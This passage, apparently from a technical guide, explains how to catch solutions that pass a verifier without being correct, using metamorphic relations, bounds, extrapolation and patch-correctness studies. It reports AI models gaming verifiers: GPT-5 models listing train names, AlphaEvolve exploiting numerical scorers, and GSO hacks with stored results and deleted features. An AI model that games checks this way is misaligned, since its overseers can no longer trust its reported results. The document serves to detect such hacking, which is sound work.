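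In some fields, theory guarantees certain relations between the answers to related inputs. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses such relations to check language models that translate a written problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations for a solver. The usual verifier compares the solver's best value with a stored answer, so it accepts wrong equations that happen to give the right value, and it cannot check new problems that have no stored answer.

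Li and Hai change the numbers in the problem and solve the equations again. If a budget rises, the best plan cannot get worse, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed. Where costs arise only from meeting demand, zero demand must cost nothing. If two products are interchangeable, swapping all their data must not change the best value. In one sample report, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890, so the equations had to be wrong. A full audit takes about 25 solver runs of a few milliseconds each.

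The audit raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An earlier method, which Li and Hai rebuilt for comparison, flagged 54.9 percent of them. That method made an extreme change to one number and reported a missing constraint if the result moved by less than 5 percent. But a correct model's result may not move at all, for example when the plan never uses up its budget, so a valid check here can require that the result not get worse but not that it change.

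Avoiding false alarms meant missing many errors. The audit caught 56.1 percent of the core mistakes that Li and Hai planted, and 40.4 percent of the faulty models that gave the right value. These models are degenerate solutions in the strict sense, and comparing their values with a perfect answer key would have caught none of them.

The guarantee also depends on reading the problem correctly. The audit has to know which number is a budget and which is a cost, and in practice a language model extracts these roles from the text. If it misreads a role, the audit can apply a mathematically certain relation to the wrong quantity and falsely reject a solution. When Li and Hai examined flagged models whose value was right, they traced only 23.2 percent of the flags to genuine defects. An additional consistency check removed most of the noise from misread roles.

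### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues designed a relation to catch the shortcut they had found in their train puzzles, where models listed each train's direction instead of giving a rule. They call the method isomorphic perturbation testing. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The genuine answer is "trains with a red car go east", and the shortcut is "train0 goes east and train1 goes west".

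The method changes only the names of the trains and cars. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule works equally well on the renamed puzzle. The shortcut uses a train name that no longer exists, so it labels nothing correctly.

In formal terms, a task $\mathcal{T} = (B, E^+, E^-)$ consists of background facts $B$, eastbound trains $E^+$ and westbound trains $E^-$. An answer $H$ solves it if $B$ and $H$ together imply that every train in $E^+$ goes east (completeness) and don't imply it for any train in $E^-$ (consistency). Let $\Phi$ be a one-to-one renaming of the objects that leaves attributes such as "red" and "short" alone, and let $\mathcal{T}^\Phi$ be the renamed task. Then

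$$H \text{ is a shortcut} \iff H \text{ solves } \mathcal{T} \text{ but does not solve } \mathcal{T}^\Phi.$$

Unlike ordinary metamorphic testing, this method needs only one answer from the language model, so it takes very little compute. The answer is a small logic program, which the verifier runs on both versions of the task, so random variation between two answers can't cause a false alarm. The method also needs no access to the model's internal workings or its reasoning.

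In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini listed the eastbound trains. In another, the larger GPT-5 disguised its shortcut as a rule, under which a train goes east if it has any of the listed cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. A check that rejected bare lists of labels would miss GPT-5's answer, but renaming catches both answers because both depend on names.

### Shortcuts rise with difficulty and effort

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 50 at each of 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. One small model, GPT-5-nano, produced nearly three quarters of these shortcuts, but the pattern holds without it. GPT-5-mini at its highest setting took one shortcut in the easier half and 82 in the harder half.

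GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high, although the high-effort counts by difficulty add up to 83. It also found more genuine solutions, as the results for the 250 hardest puzzles show.

| Reasoning effort | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250: genuine solutions | Hardest 250: shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of accepted answers, hardest 250 |
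|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 32 | about 58 | 18 | 24% |
| High | 84 | 110 | 59 | 35% |

The extra effort therefore improved the model's reasoning but made a pass less trustworthy. At high effort, GPT-5-mini passed the original verifier on 169 of the hardest puzzles but had solved only 110. About 96 percent of the GPT-5-nano answers that the verifier accepted at this level were shortcuts.

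Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, since none of the eight models they classify as trained without it took any shortcuts. The comparison supports this only loosely, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models (an open family whose training is public) took no shortcuts despite having had this training. The third, OLMo-3.1, had more of the same training than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts. These models are all old now, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones.

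### Training on the renamed task

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in whether the verifier that supplied the reward used the original task or the renamed one. Throughout both runs, they measured both rewards, each on a scale up to 10.

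In the run rewarded on the original task, the rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward on the original task then kept climbing while the reward on the renamed task levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the run rewarded on the renamed task, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This effect is much larger than the one Zhang found when comparing a leaky and a hardened test suite for short programming exercises. The kind of false accept may explain the difference. In Zhang's experiment, most undeserved rewards went to programs with ordinary bugs that varied from task to task, so training had no single habit to strengthen. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each reward makes the model more likely to do it again on the next one. The rate of false accepts before training might not reveal this danger, because a shortcut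 that the model rarely tries at first may still spread once it is rewarded.

The near-zero gap shows that the model did not learn to list names, but it does not rule out other shortcuts. The gap counts only answers that pass the original check and fail the renamed one, and the second run directly rewarded passing the renamed check. A model could describe each eastbound train by its attributes, with one clause per train, such as "it has three cars and the second is blue, or it has two cars and the first is short". Such an answer contains no names, so it passes the renamed check too, but it explains nothing. New trains that follow the true rule would expose this shortcut, and a limit on answer length might as well.

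The experiment also used one training run per verifier and one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to mathematical or causal reasoning, or to larger models. Logic puzzles suit the method unusually well because their object names are arbitrary by design and a program can replace them perfectly. In a software repository, a function's name may be part of the interface that other code relies on, and a check that renamed it would reject correct solutions.

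### Stress-testing a score

When the primary verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, a relation can specify which changes should leave the score the same. The Evaluator Stress Test (2026) applies this idea by changing superficial features of an output, such as its formatting, and checking how much the score changes. If the score falls sharply although the substance is the same, part of the original score came from those features. The test is meant for both agents in simulated environments and language models trained to get high scores from a judge.

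In reinforcement learning, its reported precision is 78.4 percent and its recall 81.7 percent, so about 22 of every 100 episodes it flags are false alarms, and it misses about 18 of every 100 episodes that contain reward hacking. These numbers are weak evidence that altering outputs helps, because an earlier version of the same work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), had already reported both figures for a set of six detectors that did not include such a test.

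Those detectors worked in other ways. One compared the reward an agent earned with its performance on the true objective, another looked for a falling correlation between the two, and others flagged unusual actions or impossibly high scores. Shihab and colleagues ran them on 15 environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, and calculated precision and recall from 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts. The labels are fairly consistent, but two of the detectors require measuring the true objective, and a developer who could do that easily would have little need for a side-check.

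### Wrong answers with the same symmetry

A relation cannot expose a faulty program $h$ that satisfies $h(t(x)) = g(h(x))$ for every input $x$, however many inputs are tested, because its wrong answers match. B satisfies the shift relation, as does a function that always returns an empty list. So would a more elaborate lookup table that subtracted the smallest endpoint from every number before the lookup and added it back to the answer. Shifting the inputs of the visible tests could never distinguish that table from a genuine solution, although adding a distant interval would.

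A change to the input can reveal a fault only if the function's answers before and after the change break the expected relation. A function that merges correctly but also joins any intervals less than 2 apart passes the shift and reordering relations on every input. It also passes the distant-interval relation as long as the new interval is at least 2 away from the others. Multiplying all the numbers by 10 exposes the fault. For [1,2],[3,4] the function returns [1,4], which implies an answer of [10,40] for the enlarged input. But the gap in that input is 10 wide, so the function returns [10,20],[30,40]. The tester can see that these answers conflict without knowing which is right.

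Li and Hai work out these blind spots for optimisation problems. If a model has one cost wrong by a constant factor, say because a truck's cost is in cents and everything else is in dollars, the result still moves in the right direction whenever that cost changes, so no test that changes one number at a time can catch the error. Swapping all the data of two interchangeable vehicles can catch it, because the factor stays with one vehicle while the numbers move to the other. No comparison can reveal a constraint that never affects the best plan in any of the altered problems. No relation of this kind can detect that the whole objective has been multiplied by a positive constant either, but this is harmless because the best plan stays the same.

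## Asking for answers outside the range that was scored

A program that is right on every small input can still be wrong on every large one. An *extrapolation check* runs a solution on inputs outside the range that the primary verifier scored, such as larger ones. Sometimes the right answers are known, and the check works like a held-out case. More often they are unknown, and the check tests whether the output is within limits that the right answer must fall within.

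Each of the three visible interval tests contains two intervals, with endpoints no greater than 8. A developer can test a list of a thousand intervals just as easily. The list [3,4],[6,7],[9,10] and so on up to [3000,3001] has a gap after every interval, so the right answer is the list itself. Solution A returns an empty list, and Solution B returns a single interval. Solution C passes because the list is already sorted, but fails if the developer reverses it.

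### Dividing a circle

The task is to write a program that returns the largest possible number of regions inside a circle when every pair of $n$ points on it is joined by a straight chord. For one to five points the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the primary verifier scores only these, a program that returns $2^{n-1}$ gets full marks. For six points it returns 32, but the right answer is 31.

A developer who doesn't know the right answer can still limit it by imagining the chords drawn one at a time. Each new chord adds one region, plus at most one more for every earlier chord it crosses. Since $n$ points have $L = \binom{n}{2} = n(n-1)/2$ chords, and two straight lines cross at most once, there are at most $L(L-1)/2$ crossings. The number of regions $R(n)$ therefore satisfies

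$$R(n) \le 1 + L + \frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

| Points | Doubling rule | Right answer | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 31 | 121 |
| 8 | 128 | 99 | 407 |
| 10 | 512 | 256 | 1,036 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 562 | 2,212 |
| 13 | **4,096** | 794 | 3,082 |

The doubling rule is wrong from six points onwards, but the bound doesn't rule it out until thirteen. A developer who checked only up to twelve points, more than twice the scored range, would accept a program whose answer for twelve is over three and a half times the correct one.

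The rule must eventually exceed the bound and fail, because it doubles with every added point while the bound grows only roughly as $n^4/8$. We can't tell from these growth rates where the failure starts, so it is best to test the largest size that the program can handle with little compute. At fifty points, the rule gives about 563 trillion regions, against a bound of 750,926.

A tighter bound can reject the rule closer to the scored range. Two chords that share an endpoint cannot cross inside the circle, so every crossing involves four different points. There are three ways to split four points into two pairs, so there are at most $3\binom{n}{4}$ crossings. This bound rejects the rule at twelve points instead of thirteen. Only one of the three pairings produces a crossing, and using that fact gives the exact answer, $1+\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{4}$, which rejects the rule at six points, but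 a developer who has derived it has already solved the task. The crude bound took much less thought and was enough to reject the rule at a large size.

An upper bound cannot catch answers that are too small. A program that returned 16 for every $n$ above 5 would pass at any size. The developer can catch it with a lower bound. Adding a point to $n$ others draws $n$ new chords, each of which creates at least one region, so $R(n+1) \ge R(n)+n$, and six points must give at least 21. The two bounds together still allow many wrong answers. A program that followed the doubling rule up to twelve points and then returned the upper bound would satisfy both at every size, but would be wrong at every size above five.

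### What theory fixes outside the range

Suppose a program predicts the speed of a ball dropped from rest, and the primary verifier compares its predictions with measurements from the first two seconds. Physics supplies several checks for later times:

| Kind of check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limiting case | At time zero the speed is zero |
| Sign | The ball never moves upwards |
| Monotonicity | The speed never falls while the ball is dropping |
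| Growth rate | The speed never exceeds $gt$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time |
| Physical bound | The energy of motion never exceeds the energy the ball has lost by descending |
| Units | Entering all lengths in feet instead of metres changes the answer only by the conversion factor |

Some of these checks are safer than others, because a one-sided limit often still holds when a complication makes an exact prediction wrong. Without air, the ball's speed would be exactly $gt$. Air resistance can only reduce that speed, so a check that requires exactly $gt$ would reject a correct program after a few seconds, but the upper limit $gt$ still holds.

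Monotonicity may not hold outside the scored range. An object dropped from the stratosphere speeds up in thin air, then slows down as the air gets denser. A check that speed always increases would work for the first two seconds, but later it would reject a program that modelled the atmosphere correctly. Before using a rule outside the scored range, a developer should know whether it follows from the task's definition or an established law, or only describes the cases seen so far. In the circle problem, "each answer is twice the previous one" describes all five scored cases, but as a check it would reject the correct program at six points.

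### Shape constraints on fitted formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. The score depends only on the measured points, so a formula can fit them well and behave absurdly elsewhere. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, tried to prevent this by building theoretical knowledge into the search. They constrained the range of a formula's output and the signs of its derivatives. For example, requiring

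$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in S$$

means that the output $f$ can never fall as the input $x_1$ rises. The region $S$ may extend beyond the measurements.

Testing the condition at sample points could miss a violation between them. Kronberger and colleagues instead used interval arithmetic, which calculates limits on a formula's output from limits on its inputs. This method never misses a violation, but its limits can be much too wide, so it can reject a formula that satisfies every constraint. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places $x - x$ between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as if they could differ.

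They tested three search methods, each with and without constraints, on 42 cases: 19 problems with known formulas, each with and without added noise, and four sets of real measurements. Each method ran 30 times per case. The searches usually found formulas that behaved as theory required when they had constraints, but rarely did without them, except on the easiest problems.

The constraints generally increased the error on the test data, which came from the same range as the training data. One method had a lower test error without constraints in 27 of the 42 cases, another in 32, and the third in 19. The table shows the median test errors for static friction, the friction between surfaces before they start to slide. A perfect formula would have an error of 0 percent, and one that always predicts the average would have an error of 100 percent.

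| Search method | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| The same, with numerical tuning | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Search over a restricted family of formulas | 4.5% | 11.8% |

Kronberger and colleagues compared plots outside the training range instead of measuring errors there. The unconstrained friction formulas gave extreme predictions in that region, and many went towards infinity at temperatures near zero. The constrained formulas behaved much more sensibly. Part of this improvement was guaranteed because the search had enforced the constraints over the wider region, and a formula with the right slope everywhere can still predict the wrong friction.

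The theoretical knowledge itself probably didn't raise the error. A different technique, which fits polynomials under the same constraints, had an error of 1.8 percent on static friction, lower than any of the unconstrained searches. Kronberger and colleagues suggest that the constraints may have slowed the searches or reduced the variety of formulas they explored, or that the overly wide limits may have removed good candidates, but they do not establish the cause. Two of the methods gave every formula that violated a constraint the worst possible score, and the choice between a penalty and outright rejection may matter as much as the constraint. Applying the constraints only to the finished formula would avoid slowing the search, but in these experiments few formulas would have passed.

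### Scores that are too good

When the primary verifier gives a numerical score, a proven limit on that score is an especially easy check to use, since it doesn't require another run. Georgiev and colleagues saw its value in their first problem with AlphaEvolve. They wanted a function that made a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible, and mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimates and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say that in another attempt they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a setup that had worked on similar problems.

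In another problem, the impossible score exposed a mistake in the scorer's geometry. The question was how few triangles a large network can contain, given the share of its possible links that are present. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The scorer joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. Soon the area was smaller than the area under the curve already proved optimal. The true curve bulges upwards in places, and AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. No real networks lay along those lines. Georgiev and colleagues replaced them with lines based on a proven limit to how fast the curve can rise, and the search then converged to the right answer.

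They caught this error because they had chosen a problem with a known solution. On an open problem, a solution that exploits the scorer can look like a discovery. One precaution is to rescore the winning solution more precisely. For a problem about the largest and smallest values of a polynomial on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues sampled relatively few points during the search, then checked the results with more. Another problem was whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal thickness can all touch one another. There, they required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100, so that the search couldn't use almost parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

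A limit that is believed but not proven is riskier to check against. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of coefficients made a certain inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding counterexamples for all the other pairs, but it found none for some of them. A check that required the expected result would have wrongly counted this as a failure of the search. The researchers had overlooked the consequences of the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They turned AlphaEvolve's result into two new conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

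Google Cloud's advice page for AlphaEvolve users, *Reward hacking prevention*, similarly recommends validating the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment, to guard against programs that exploit the evaluator. It also advises fixing the evaluator's random seeds, which makes scores repeatable. But a program can detect a fixed seed, as one of the patches in Rajan's audit did, so the final validation should use new seeds.

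Google Cloud also recommends checking the running time, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hardcoded the answer. A short running time is a sensible reason to look at the code, but not to reject it automatically, because the exact formula for the circle problem also finishes in microseconds.

### Requiring one program to work for many sizes

Extrapolation can also be part of the score. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "generalizer mode" in which AlphaEvolve writes a program that should work for every size $n$, and the score averages the program's results over many sizes. They found that programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes. They suggest that less data made it more likely to find more fundamental ideas.

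They used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. The grid's side is a prime number $p$, and the score averaged the results for many large primes. When a construction worked well for many of them, Google's reasoning system Deep Think tried to derive a formula for the size of the set. The researchers then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one three-dimensional case, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof also turned Deep Think's argument into a proof that Lean could check. The proof covers every prime that the statement allows, including those that were never tested.

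In four dimensions, Deep Think's formula gave the main terms of the size, plus an error that grows no faster than a constant times $p^{3/2}$. The formula didn't specify the constant, so no finite list of sizes could contradict it, and the researchers had to check the proof by hand. Growth-rate claims generally have this weakness. No finite range of sizes can test "at most proportional to $n^2$", but a single size can disprove "at most $5n^2$" because that claim gives the constant.

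Sometimes the sizes that would show whether a solution works in general are too large to test. In one problem, the goal is to find a set of $N$ numbers, modulo a prime $p$, that has few different sums and few different products. When $N$ is about $\sqrt{p}$, the best known constructions have about $N^{3/2}$ different sums or products, whichever is more numerous. With primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that the gain came from the small size of the sets and would vanish as $N$ grew.

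They traced the slow disappearance to a term that depends on $\log\log N$. For a prime near a billion, $N$ is about 32,000 and $\log\log N$ is about 2.3. Doubling that value would take a set of more than $10^{46}$ numbers. A test at ten or a thousand times the scored size would have shown almost the same advantage, so only a theoretical analysis could show that it was temporary.

### Speed-ups the hardware cannot deliver

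Programs that optimise other code invite a physical check, because a computer can move only so much data per second. If any correct version of a routine must read $D$ bytes from memory, and the memory delivers at most $B$ bytes per second, the routine needs at least $D/B$ seconds. When the original takes $T$ seconds, no replacement can exceed a speed-up of

$$\frac{T}{D/B} = \frac{TB}{D}.$$

Suppose the routine takes 2 seconds and must read 10 gigabytes on a machine whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second. The best possible time is 0.1 seconds, which is 20 times faster. A reported speed-up of 300 times means the new code skipped some of the work, reused a stored answer or interfered with the clock. The bound must count only data that every correct program has to read from main memory. Counting the arithmetic operations in the original code is unsafe because a better algorithm may need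 far fewer.

Such a bound catches only extreme claims. GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software, shows how much lies below it. Epoch AI explains that GSO's tasks come from optimisations that programmers had already made in packages on GitHub. An attempt succeeds if the code passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 percent of the human programmer's speed-up.

Shetty and Jain (2025), writing for the benchmark's team, added a detector that uses GPT-5 to compare each patch with the tests and the expert's solution, and takes the majority of several independent verdicts. Averaged across models, it classified 30 percent of all attempts as hacks. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18 percent of all attempts were hacks that passed. For OpenAI's o3, an older model, 30 percent of attempts were hacks that passed. The hacks included stored results, code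 fitted to the test inputs and deleted features. The team tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it reported, which helps reduce false alarms but gives little idea of how many hacks it missed.

An upper limit on speed would probably have caught few of these hacks. Shetty and Jain report that hack rates fell as they raised the required speed-up, so most of the hacks were too slow to match the expert. The 95 percent threshold therefore filters out many hacks, but it can't catch one that is fast enough to meet it.

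Measuring how the running time grows may work better than limiting a single speed-up. In one GSO task, code had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, so that it could copy the rows as one block. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so for rows 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 it wrongly returned rows 0 to 4. The tests contained no such list. Any correct check of an arbitrary list must look at every number, so its running time must grow with the list's length. Timing the code on increasingly long lists could have exposed the shortcut without anyone having to think of a list that breaks it.

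When theory supplies no limit, a developer can compare scores with one another. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how it searched for cheating on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The evaluators first read the runs with unusually high scores. In the three families of tasks where this turned up hacks, they then read every run and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed to raise the score. METR says comparing scores does not work on another of its collections, where many tasks have only two possible scores.

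### Correct solutions that fail the check

An extrapolation check can also reject a solution that does everything the task requires. One of AlphaEvolve's problems came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. When the side length $n$ is a perfect square, the minimum is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$. Since 2025 is $45^2$, the competition answer is 2,112.

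Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every $n$, but scored it only on perfect squares. It produced programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but a plot of one program's results shows that it was optimal for only some of the other sizes. That program is a degenerate solution to the task as instructed, and a single test at a size such as 2024 might have caught it. But the same test could wrongly reject the program if the goal were only to construct the tiling in the original competition question, which it does correctly.

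The same can happen with the interval task. Suppose the intervals are appointments within one day, and the task statement says that all endpoints are whole minutes from 0 to 1,440. A program that marks every covered half-minute, like the slow one that can supply answers for held-out cases, would be right on every permitted input but might run out of memory on an endpoint of a trillion. That failure would not show whether the program can merge appointments. If the statement had set no limit on the endpoints, the same failure would be a fault.

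## Measuring what the checks catch and what they wrongly reject

A developer can test side-checks by running them on finished solutions, some known to be genuine and others known to be degenerate. All the solutions should pass the primary verifier, since a side-check matters only for those that do. The developer runs every check on every solution and records the false accepts and false rejects.

For the interval task, the genuine set could contain the standard solution, the slow program that marks every half-unit, and a program that sorts the endpoints and counts how many intervals are open at each. The degenerate set could contain solutions A, B and C, and two faulty programs described earlier, here called D and E. D also joins intervals less than 2 apart, and E always keeps the second interval's end when it joins two.

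All eight programs pass the visible tests. The table shows how they do on four checks: two properties tested on random lists, the relation tested by inserting a distant interval between the two intervals in a visible test, and the held-out case [5,8],[1,2],[2,3].

| Solution | In order, none touching | Every input interval covered | Distant interval between | Held-out case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
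| Three genuine programs | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| A (lookup table) | missed | **caught** | **caught** | **caught** |
| B (one big interval) | missed | missed | **caught** | **caught** |
| C (no sorting) | **caught** | missed | **caught** | **caught** |
| D (joins across small gaps) | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| E (keeps the wrong end) | missed | **caught** | missed | missed |

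The distant interval and the held-out case each catch three of the five solutions, the most of any check, but they catch the same three, so running both is no better than running one. The coverage property catches only two, but one is E, which the other two checks miss, so adding it to either of them brings the total to four. No check catches D, so the developer needs to add a check that the output covers nothing extra. Totals alone don't show these overlaps and gaps, so the developer should keep the result for every pair of solution and check.

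### Deciding which solutions are genuine

Degenerate solutions can come from an audit of the verifier, from cheats caught earlier, or from mutation testing. Genuine solutions should be written independently by several people, because a check may fit a single reference solution too closely. If a check has an adjustable threshold, the developer should set it using some of these solutions and measure the errors on the rest.

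The labels can be wrong. In automated program repair, researchers usually judge a patch by comparing it with the fix that the project's developers wrote. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, collected 97 patches that other researchers had judged equivalent but not identical to the developers' fix. Random tests showed that 10 were wrong, and the researchers who had approved those patches agreed that all 10 were wrong. Two of them inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, which made the program run out of memory on some inputs.

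Judges also disagree about whether a patch is correct. Three repair tools produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. One team called it correct, another team and a group of outside programmers called it wrong, and a third team could not decide. After an email discussion, two of the teams agreed that it was correct.

Label errors distort the measurements most when the checks are accurate. If one in ten solutions labeled genuine is wrong, a check that correctly rejects only those solutions will appear to have a false-reject rate of 10 percent.

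### How many degenerate solutions remain

Suppose 1,000 solutions pass the primary verifier and 200 of them are degenerate. Together, the side-checks miss 10 percent of degenerate solutions and reject 3 percent of genuine ones. They remove 180 degenerate solutions and 24 genuine ones, leaving 20 degenerate and 776 genuine. The degenerate share falls from 20 percent to about 2.5 percent (20 of 796).

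In general, let $d$ be the degenerate share among solutions that pass the verifier, $m$ the share of degenerate solutions that the checks miss, and $r$ the share of genuine solutions that they reject. The degenerate share among the survivors is

$$\frac{dm}{dm+(1-d)(1-r)}.$$

The same checks can be a bargain or a waste, depending on $d$:

| Degenerate among 1,000 | Degenerate removed | Genuine removed | Degenerate share of what remains |
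|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 29 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 180 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 800 | 720 | 6 | 29% |

When only 20 solutions are degenerate, the checks reject more good solutions than degenerate ones. When 800 are degenerate, the checks rarely reject a good solution, but nearly a third of the solutions they accept are still degenerate. A developer therefore needs to estimate $d$ as well as the two error rates. The leakiness audit described earlier provides an estimate of $d$ if a stronger suite exists.

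### Checks with the same blind spot

Suppose the developer adds a second set of checks that also misses 10 percent of degenerate solutions. If the two sets' misses are independent, 1 percent of degenerate solutions, or 2 out of 200, get past both.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that 8 percent of degenerate solutions are invisible to both sets. Each set then misses these, along with a further 2 percent of its own. Even if those extra misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

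$$0.08 + 0.92\left(\frac{0.02}{0.92}\right)^2 \approx 0.0804,$$

or about 8 percent. That is 16 solutions out of 200, compared with 20 for the first set alone. The second set removes four more degenerate solutions and, if it also rejects 3 percent of genuine ones independently, costs another 23 good ones. A third or tenth set with the same blind spot would never bring the total below 16.

Checks based on the same idea, like the four metamorphic relations that B satisfies, miss some of the same degenerate solutions. A developer can estimate the overlap between two checks from the table of individual results by comparing the fraction of degenerate solutions that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

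### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Program repair has the best measurements of what side-checks catch and what they wrongly reject, because researchers have spent over a decade collecting patches that pass a project's tests and working out which are correct. Many of their experiments use Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, each with the developers' fix.

In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined three repair tools and found that 92 to 98 percent of the patches that passed the tests were wrong, according to Ye and colleagues. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, add that most of the patches Qi and colleagues studied avoided the bug by deleting functionality. Also in 2015, Smith and colleagues confirmed that patches from two of the best-known tools did not generalise beyond the tests. In a later study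 of 47 bugs for which three tools had found passing patches, only 9 had a correct fix.

One such patch was meant to fix a chart that crashed when it had no data. The tool made the drawing function return immediately by adding a line at the top. The program could no longer draw anything, but the tests only checked that drawing did not cause an error.

### Tests generated from the faulty program

Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen the tests automatically with EvoSuite, a tool that writes tests for Java code by running the program and recording what it does as the expected behaviour. If the program has a bug, the buggy behaviour is recorded as correct. In their example, a calculator wrongly subtracts whenever the first number is 10, so the generated test for the inputs 10 and 8 would pass only if the answer were 2.

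Their procedure adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns the repair tool, Nopol, after each one. If Nopol can no longer find a patch within twice its original time, the procedure discards the new test, on the assumption that it contradicts the human-written ones.

A study of 224 bugs distinguishes patches that leave part of the bug unfixed from patches that break something that used to work. The generated tests reduced new breakage for 16 of the 19 bugs where it was an issue, and did not spoil any patch that was already correct. They did little for bugs that were only partly fixed. The tests' recorded answers were right on inputs where the program already worked, which protected that behavior, but they were wrong on inputs that triggered the bug, so they could not show what a complete fix should do.

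The procedure was also slow because it reran the repair tool for every test. For two of the bugs, a single round of generated tests usually took more than 13 hours.

### Comparing how the program runs

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, avoided the need for right answers by comparing the program's behaviour before and after the patch. A correct patch should hardly change what happens on tests that already passed, but should change what happens on tests that failed. Their method records the sequence of statements that each test executes. For two sequences $a$ and $b$, it computes

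$$\text{distance}(a,b) = 1-\frac{|\text{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where LCS is the longest sequence that can be obtained from both by deleting steps. Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

The method rejects a patch if the largest distance on any passing test is at least 0.25 or at least the average distance on the failing tests. It rejects the chart patch because a test that used to draw a chart now skips the whole drawing function. Xiong and colleagues also generated new inputs and gave each one the passing or failing label of the existing test it most resembled when run.

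On 139 patches from earlier repair tools, the method caught 62 of 110 wrong patches and rejected none of the 29 correct ones. Without the generated inputs, it caught 54. Most patches took between 5 and 10 minutes to check. With the threshold lowered to 0.05, the method caught 71 wrong patches but also rejected four correct ones.

Zero false rejects out of 29 is limited evidence of a low false-reject rate, because a check that rejects 10 percent of correct patches would still accept 29 in a row about one time in twenty. When Xiong and colleagues ran the method on 194 fixes written by developers, it rejected 16, or 8 percent. The developers had often rearranged the code, so the program reached the same result through different steps.

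### Random tests and invariants from the developers' fix

Ye and colleagues generated tests from the developers' fix instead of the faulty program, so the recorded answers are usually right. They ran EvoSuite and a second test generator, Randoop, 30 times each on every bug, and rejected any patch whose results differed from those of the developers' fix. The 638 patches came from 14 repair tools. The tests caught 274 (72 percent) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged wrong. For a compiler, whose inputs are complicated to build, they caught only 9 of 37 wrong patches.

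Ye and colleagues report a false-reject rate of 2.3 percent, with the tests wrongly rejecting 6 of 257 patches labelled correct. But 160 of those patches differed from the developers' fix only in formatting and comments, so no comparison with that fix could have rejected them. Without these and the 10 patches that turned out to be wrong, the rate is 6 of 87, or 7 percent, which is the better guide for solutions written independently of the reference.

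In one of the six mistakes, the test used a negative number as an error tolerance, which makes no sense. In another, the test required 15.104412573075516 and the patch returned 15.104412573075518. Two patches raised the right error from a different function, and two others differed from the developers' fix in places where the fix itself had a weakness.

The whole exercise took about 280 hours of computing, or 26 minutes per patch, and nearly 90 percent of that time went to generating tests. Reusing tests from earlier studies caught 219 of the 381 wrong patches without spending any time on generation.

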